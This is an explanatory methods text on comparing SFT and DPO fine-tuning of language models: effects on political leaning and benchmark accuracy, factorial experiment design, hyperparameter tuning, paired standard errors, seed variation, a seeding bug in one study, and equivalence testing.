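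To measure how much of a model's political leaning survives the final training stage, researchers prepared 11 SFT checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, with leanings from one extreme to the other, and trained each on the same range of final-stage datasets. A second round of SFT on balanced data removed the leaning from every checkpoint. DPO on balanced data left most of it in place, and reversing an extreme leaning with DPO took data with a clear majority of opposing answers. DPO's result therefore depended more on the starting model than SFT's did. The order of DPO and GRPO also mattered, since models that ended with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance in their training data less than models that ended with DPO.

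Liu and colleagues also ran general benchmarks. The table shows accuracy after training on direct answers, averaged over the 11 mixtures of opinion.

| Stages | Llama MMLU | Llama GSM8K | Qwen3 MMLU | Qwen3 GSM8K | OLMo 2 MMLU | OLMo 2 GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.8 | 49.7 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 64.5 | 68.8 |
| SFT | 61.7 | 39.8 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| SFT, DPO | 62.0 | 42.4 | 76.8 | 84.0 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
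| SFT, GRPO | 61.7 | 40.8 | 77.1 | 83.9 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 62.2 | 40.4 | 76.8 | 83.7 | 61.5 | 66.8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 62.2 | 41.9 | 76.8 | 83.6 | 61.9 | 65.9 |

Nearly all of the MMLU loss was already present after SFT. Adding DPO, GRPO or both changed the score by at most half a point, and none of the later stages produced the kind of recovery that CapTrack found when DPO followed SFT. Swapping the order of DPO and GRPO did not measurably change MMLU in Llama or Qwen3, and changed it by 0.4 points in OLMo 2. On GSM8K, the two orders differed by at most 1.5 points.

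The later stages may have had little effect because their learning rates were low. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT but only 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO and GRPO. They put SFT first in every path, so the results do not show what would happen if SFT came after DPO.

Whether the training answers included reasoning mattered far more than the order of the later stages. When the training data included reasoning before each answer, the Llama model that had SFT, GRPO and then DPO scored 49.2% on GSM8K instead of 41.9%, but 52.5% on MMLU instead of 62.2%. Part of the MMLU drop could come from a change in how the model answers, since the test compared the probabilities of the options and didn't let the model reason first.

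## How should a comparison of SFT and DPO be controlled?

A fair comparison starts both methods from the same checkpoint, tunes each properly and repeats every run with several random seeds. It also has to vary the length of SFT to test whether long SFT makes DPO more harmful. None of the studies described so far does all of this, so the experiment below is a proposal.

### A factorial experiment

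The experiment starts with one base model and trains it with SFT for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. The design is factorial, so each checkpoint is used with all three second stages: no further training, more SFT on the chosen answers from a preference dataset, and DPO on the full pairs. With three random seeds, this gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 final models. Twelve of them are the SFT checkpoints themselves, so the experiment requires 12 SFT runs and 24 second-stage runs.

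Each SFT length needs its own run. Saving checkpoints from a single eight-epoch run would take less compute, but the learning rate usually falls over a run, so it would still be high at the two-epoch checkpoint, whereas a complete two-epoch run ends with it near zero.

The seed should change the order of the data in both the SFT and DPO stages. If every DPO run starts from the same SFT checkpoint, as all eight of Yuan's did, the results show how much DPO varies between runs but not how much SFT does.

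In the standard setup, DPO also uses its starting checkpoint as the reference model, so a longer SFT stage changes both the starting point and the reference. An extra arm could start from the eight-epoch checkpoint and use the one-epoch checkpoint as its reference. Comparing it with the ordinary eight-epoch DPO arm would show how much the choice of reference affects the result.

### What each comparison isolates

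| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint minus base model | The effect of the first SFT stage |
| DPO minus its own starting checkpoint | The whole effect of the DPO stage |
| More SFT minus its own starting checkpoint | The effect of further training on the new prompts and chosen answers |
| DPO minus more SFT, from the same checkpoint | The effect of using the preference loss instead of imitation |
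| DPO's effect after 8 epochs minus its effect after 1 | Whether longer SFT makes DPO more harmful |

Many studies leave out the arm with more SFT. Without it, a loss that comes from the new text looks like a loss caused by DPO. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) included this arm in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, which tested nine versions of DPO on models that read medical images. One version lowered the completeness of LLaVA-Med's radiology reports by 4.81 points, but SFT built on the same 10,000 instructions lowered it by 4.87. Gains need the same comparison. The best version of DPO raised the model's accuracy on questions about images by 3.3 points, and SFT raised it by 2.3.

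The SFT and DPO arms can also move in opposite directions, as they did when Ettinger and colleagues tried both methods on an Olmo 3 model. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) predicts similar results in the special case where the chosen answers are fixed and the model being trained writes the rejected ones, because DPO then comes close to SFT on the chosen answers.

If DPO lowers general accuracy, further arms can help identify the cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes several useful ones, all trained on the same 5,000 preference pairs. One swaps the chosen and rejected answers at random in half the pairs, which keeps the DPO loss function but removes any consistent preference. If general accuracy falls as much in that arm as under ordinary DPO, the content of the preferences is not the cause. Another arm removes the reference model from DPO, and another adds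 a KL penalty to SFT. Together, these two arms test whether staying close to a reference model protects other abilities, as Thede and colleagues suspect.

### Charging DPO with damage from SFT

The scores below are invented. They are averages on general benchmarks, and the base model scores 66.0.

| SFT epochs | No second stage | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
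| 4 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| 8 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 59.3 |

Suppose a developer compares a one-epoch SFT model that scores 65.0 with a DPO model that scores 59.3, and reports that DPO lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. The DPO model started from the eight-epoch SFT checkpoint, which already scored only 59.5. The seven extra epochs of SFT account for 5.5 points of the difference and DPO for 0.2.

In this example, DPO lowers accuracy by 0.6 points after one epoch of SFT and by 0.2 after eight, so longer SFT does not make DPO more harmful. More SFT after eight epochs lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, so DPO is also the milder way to use the preference data. If the eight-epoch DPO model had scored 56.5 instead, the drop from DPO would have been 3.0 points, compared with 0.6 after one epoch, which would be evidence that a long SFT stage makes DPO itself more damaging.

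### What to match

The SFT and DPO runs have to start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts. Which other quantities to hold equal depends on the question the researcher wants to answer.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Which method does more harm in the same number of steps? | The size of the steps and the amount of text |
| Answer tokens | Which does more harm for the same amount of text? | The number of updates, or how often each answer appears |
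| Target gain | Which loses less for the same improvement? | The amount of training, and how well the target test suits each method |
| KL divergence from the checkpoint | Which does more harm for the same movement? | The amount learned |

Some of these quantities cannot be matched at the same time. With 10,000 pairs of 200-token answers, one epoch of DPO covers 4 million answer tokens, while one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers covers 2 million. Giving SFT a second epoch equalises the token counts, but at the same batch size it also doubles the number of SFT updates.

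If DPO forgets less because it changes the model less, comparing it with SFT at equal KL divergence hides an advantage that a developer would see in practice. This comparison is still useful for finding out why one method forgets less.

Gain on the target task is closest to what developers care about, but the choice of target can favour one method. DPO uses preference pairs to teach a model to write answers that people or judges prefer, so a chat test suits it, while a test of reproducing worked solutions suits SFT. A comparison is more convincing if its result holds for both kinds of target.

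Comparing one DPO run with one SFT run can also mislead, because the two may differ in how much they gain on the target. Suppose DPO gains 6 points on the target and loses 1.0 point of general accuracy, while SFT with the same number of updates gains 10 and loses 3.0. SFT loses three times as much general accuracy in this pair, but at a lower learning rate it might gain 6 points and lose 0.8, slightly less than DPO loses for the same gain.

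Plotting each run's loss in general accuracy against its target gain avoids having to pick one match between the methods. Each method is run at several settings, and its curve consists of the runs that no other run of that method beats on both measures. If one method's curve has a smaller loss at every gain, that method is better on these tests. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much gain the developer needs. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses this kind of plot and varies the settings that matter most for each method, such as the learning rate for full fine-tuning and the rank for LoRA.

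Developers who need to pick one run from each curve should use the same rule for every method. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* argues that the rule should count both new-task gain and retained ability. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses a simple version of this rule for its low-rate SFT baseline, choosing the highest learning rate that keeps average forgetting on validation benchmarks below two points. Picking runs by target score alone favours strong training, so the comparison shows less about how well each method could have preserved other abilities.

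### Why each arm needs tuning

Mahadik and colleagues' sweep of DPO settings, published in October 2026, shows how much a comparison can depend on tuning. They trained Qwen3 models with SFT, then ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. At 4 billion parameters, they tried 18 combinations of learning rate and β.

The best and worst combinations of settings were about 295 points apart in Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, so the choice of settings mattered more than whether to run DPO. The worst combination ended below the SFT checkpoint, by about 119 points if the 176-point gain came from the best one. A researcher who tried only one combination could have found either a large benefit or clear harm.

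Choosing settings by validation loss, the usual shortcut, did not work. Validation loss is the DPO loss on held-out pairs. Mahadik and colleagues scored the lowest-loss setting's benchmark performance on a scale from 0, the best setting in the grid, to 1, the worst. Over five model sizes, the lowest-loss setting averaged 0.62 on chat tests and 0.50 on static tests, which have fixed questions and answers. In the smallest model, it was the worst setting for chat. Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β are not comparable. But ranking learning rates separately at each β did not help consistently.

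The best settings also differed between chat and static tests. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for static tests. At 8 billion, the two rates differed by a factor of ten. A study that tunes DPO for chat and then measures general accuracy therefore finds the accuracy loss of a chat-tuned run, which may be larger than the smallest loss DPO can achieve. The static tests did not agree well with each other, so tuning on one does not prevent losses on the others.

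Reusing settings from another project is risky for the same reason. When Mahadik and colleagues kept the SFT checkpoints but switched the preference data to UltraFeedback, the best of nine shared settings on the original data became the worst on the new data at both 8 and 14 billion parameters.

In the factorial experiment, the best DPO settings after one epoch of SFT may not be the best after eight. Mahadik and colleagues did not test this, because they used one SFT recipe for all their main runs. Their 18 runs at 4 billion parameters took 1,787 GPU-hours of training, or about 100 each, so testing nine DPO settings at each of four SFT lengths would take about 3,600. Stopping weaker runs early can reduce this, because the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Stopping all 36 runs at that point and finishing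 only the best two at each length would take about 1,640 GPU-hours.

The arm with more SFT should be tuned as carefully as the DPO arm. If a researcher tries nine settings for DPO and one for SFT, DPO has nine chances at a lucky score and SFT has only one. Running the same number of trials for each makes the comparison fairer, and the final scores should come from new seeds and from questions not used in tuning. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the grid is too small. This was the case on the original data, where the setting with the best average across all benchmarks used the lowest β in the grid at every model size.

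Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with one seed. Small differences between neighbouring settings could therefore be due to chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 18 noisy scores probably overstates the true range.

### Standard errors and paired differences

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

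$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.1 percentage points for a model that scores 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and 0.4 points for one that scores 65% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a GSM8K score of 80% is consistent with a true accuracy between about 78% and 82%.

The difference between two separately tested models is noisier still, with a standard error of about 1.6 points on GSM8K. But a comparison of SFT and DPO uses the same questions for both models, and both models find many of the same questions easy or hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. When every answer is either right or wrong, the calculation needs only the number of questions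 that the second model loses (b) and the number that it gains (c):

$$d=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \text{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose an SFT checkpoint solves 1,055 GSM8K problems. After DPO, the model fails 60 of those and solves 34 that the checkpoint failed, so its accuracy falls from 80.0% to 78.0%. The paired standard error is 0.73 points, which makes the two-point loss 2.7 standard errors. The same loss is only 1.3 unpaired standard errors, so an analyst who ignored the pairing would dismiss it as noise.

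Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) turn the same counts into an exact test in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If the two models are equally accurate, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of at least 60 losses among 94 changed answers is about 0.005. They designed the test for compressed models, where only a loss matters. Either DPO or more SFT could come out ahead, so comparing them needs the two-sided version, which doubles the probability to about 0.01. On a suite of about 20,000 questions, the test detected a loss of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

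Testing all 36 models on the same hardware and software removes one avoidable source of noise. When Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding error causes these switches, and it can change a generated answer even when the model always picks its most likely token.

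The simple formulas also assume that the questions are independent. DROP has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Repeated runs also violate this assumption. Testing three seeds on GSM8K produces 3,957 answers to only 1,319 problems, so the analysis should average each problem's scores across seeds before calculating the standard error.

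Repeated sampling helps most on small tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the paired standard error falls from about four points with one sampled answer per problem to between one and two points when many answers are averaged. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this analysis for both paired and clustered results.

### Variation between seeds

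A test on individual questions can show that one DPO model is worse than one SFT model, but not that DPO is the worse method, because another run of either method might score differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation by changing only the seed, which set the data order and the initial LoRA weights. The variance between training runs was about twice the variance that the usual error bars cover.

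The factorial design also allows pairing here. Each DPO model has a starting checkpoint with the same seed, so subtracting the checkpoint's score removes the score differences that come from variation between SFT runs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculates DPO's gain this way for five seeds, and the variation between seeds was much smaller than the gain itself.

With only three seeds, if DPO's effect has a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds, the 95% interval for its average at one SFT length is ±1.5 points. Estimating that standard deviation from all four lengths together narrows the interval to ±0.8 points, provided the spread is similar at each length.

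Comparing DPO's effect after one epoch of SFT with its effect after eight is less precise, and can detect only a change of about 1.4 points or more. Fitting a straight line through all 12 effects, one for each SFT length and seed, lowers this threshold to about 1.0 point if the effect changes by the same amount with each doubling of SFT. The design can therefore detect a large interaction between SFT length and DPO, but not one of half a point.

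### The seeding bug in Li's comparison

Repeated runs are useful only if changing the seed changes the training. In Li's comparison of eight training methods, the first SFT and DPO runs appeared to use several seeds but were copies of one another. The software shuffled the training data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which uses seed 0 unless the program sets another, and Li's program did not. Every run therefore saw the data in the same order, and because nothing else in the training was random, the final weights were identical. DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with all three seeds.

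Li fixed the bug and retrained the models. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Method, 1.5B | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 |

The ranking of the methods did not change, but the original DPO and SimPO scores were higher than all three of their replacements. SFT's lead over DPO grew from 3.5 points to 5.3. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.45% and 12.43%, a gap as large as many reported effects.

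Li's published standard deviations are also slightly too small, because Li divides by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one. With three runs, the correction raises DPO's standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.75.

The bug may also have affected Li's test of 20 versions of DPO. Li reports that 12 of them ended with identical losses across all five seeds, yet the accuracy of every version varied between seeds. Li does not explain how both can be true.

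A standard deviation of exactly zero across seeds is a warning sign that the seed may not be changing the training data. Researchers can check this before a large experiment by printing the first few training examples for two seeds and confirming that they differ. They can also test the whole procedure on cases where the answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for a different kind of measurement, first comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then testing cases with a known change. For SFT and DPO, a run with a far too high learning rate could provide the known change.

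### Multiple comparisons

A comparison with four SFT lengths, two second stages and five benchmarks allows 40 tests of whether a second stage changed a score. If neither second stage had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% significance level would be 87%.

The simplest protection against false positives is to name one main comparison before training, such as DPO's average effect over all SFT lengths on one general average. The other comparisons can then use a stricter significance threshold, which would be 0.125% for 40 tests with the Bonferroni correction that Li applied. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one test. Pooling all the questions works best when the loss is spread over every benchmark. If the loss is confined to one benchmark, it is better to test only the largest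 standardised drop and correct for having selected it. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from separate tests on each benchmark, is a compromise between the two.

Stricter thresholds make real effects harder to detect. Li states that five seeds per method give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. But plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With that much variation, an ordinary unpaired test would need about 80 seeds per method to have the same chance, even without the Bonferroni correction.

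### Testing for the absence of a meaningful loss

If a test finds no significant loss, the loss may be absent or the experiment may be too small to detect it. To support a claim that DPO preserves general accuracy, researchers need an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard method, called two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest change that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain of that size:

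$$t_L=\frac{\bar d+\delta}{\text{SE}},\qquad t_U=\frac{\bar d-\delta}{\text{SE}}$$

Here d̄ is the average difference and SE is its standard error. The result counts as equivalent if t_L is above the critical value and t_U is below the negative of that value. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

Suppose δ is 1 point and DPO changes the general average by −0.5, −0.2 and +0.1 points in three seeds. The mean is −0.2, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.3/√3 = 0.173. This gives t_L = 0.8/0.173 = 4.6 and t_U = −1.2/0.173 = −6.9. With three seeds the critical value is 2.92, so both tests pass. The 90% interval runs from −0.7 to +0.3, so the researcher can rule out a loss of one point.

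If the changes are instead −1.0, −0.2 and +0.6, the mean is still −0.2, but the standard error is 0.46, t_L is only 1.7 and the interval runs from −1.5 to +1.1. Neither mean differs significantly from zero in an ordinary significance test, but only the first set of results is evidence that DPO preserved accuracy.

A result can also differ significantly from zero and still be equivalent, if the loss is real but smaller than δ. When only a loss matters, the test against −δ is enough.

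Researchers should choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin makes almost anything equivalent. Yuan set it at five points in advance and required both the interval over seeds and the interval over test items to fit inside it. Five points would be too wide for an average over general benchmarks, where many of the disputed losses are one or two points. Narrower margins need more runs. If the true effect is zero and the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds, Lakens's formula gives about 13 seeds for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within half a point.

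### Reporting checklist

A report that compares SFT and DPO should give:

- the starting checkpoint and its number of SFT epochs, and the reference model and β for DPO;
- scores for the base model, the starting checkpoint and the final model on the same benchmarks, in percentage points;
- the test prompts, chat template and scoring rule;
- the number of prompts, updates and answer tokens in each arm, with the target gain and KL divergence;
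- every setting tried in each arm, and the rule for choosing between them;
- the result for each seed, with a check that the seeds changed the order of the data;
- paired differences with confidence intervals, and the answers to individual questions;
- the main comparison and the equivalence margin, both fixed before training, and the total number of tests.
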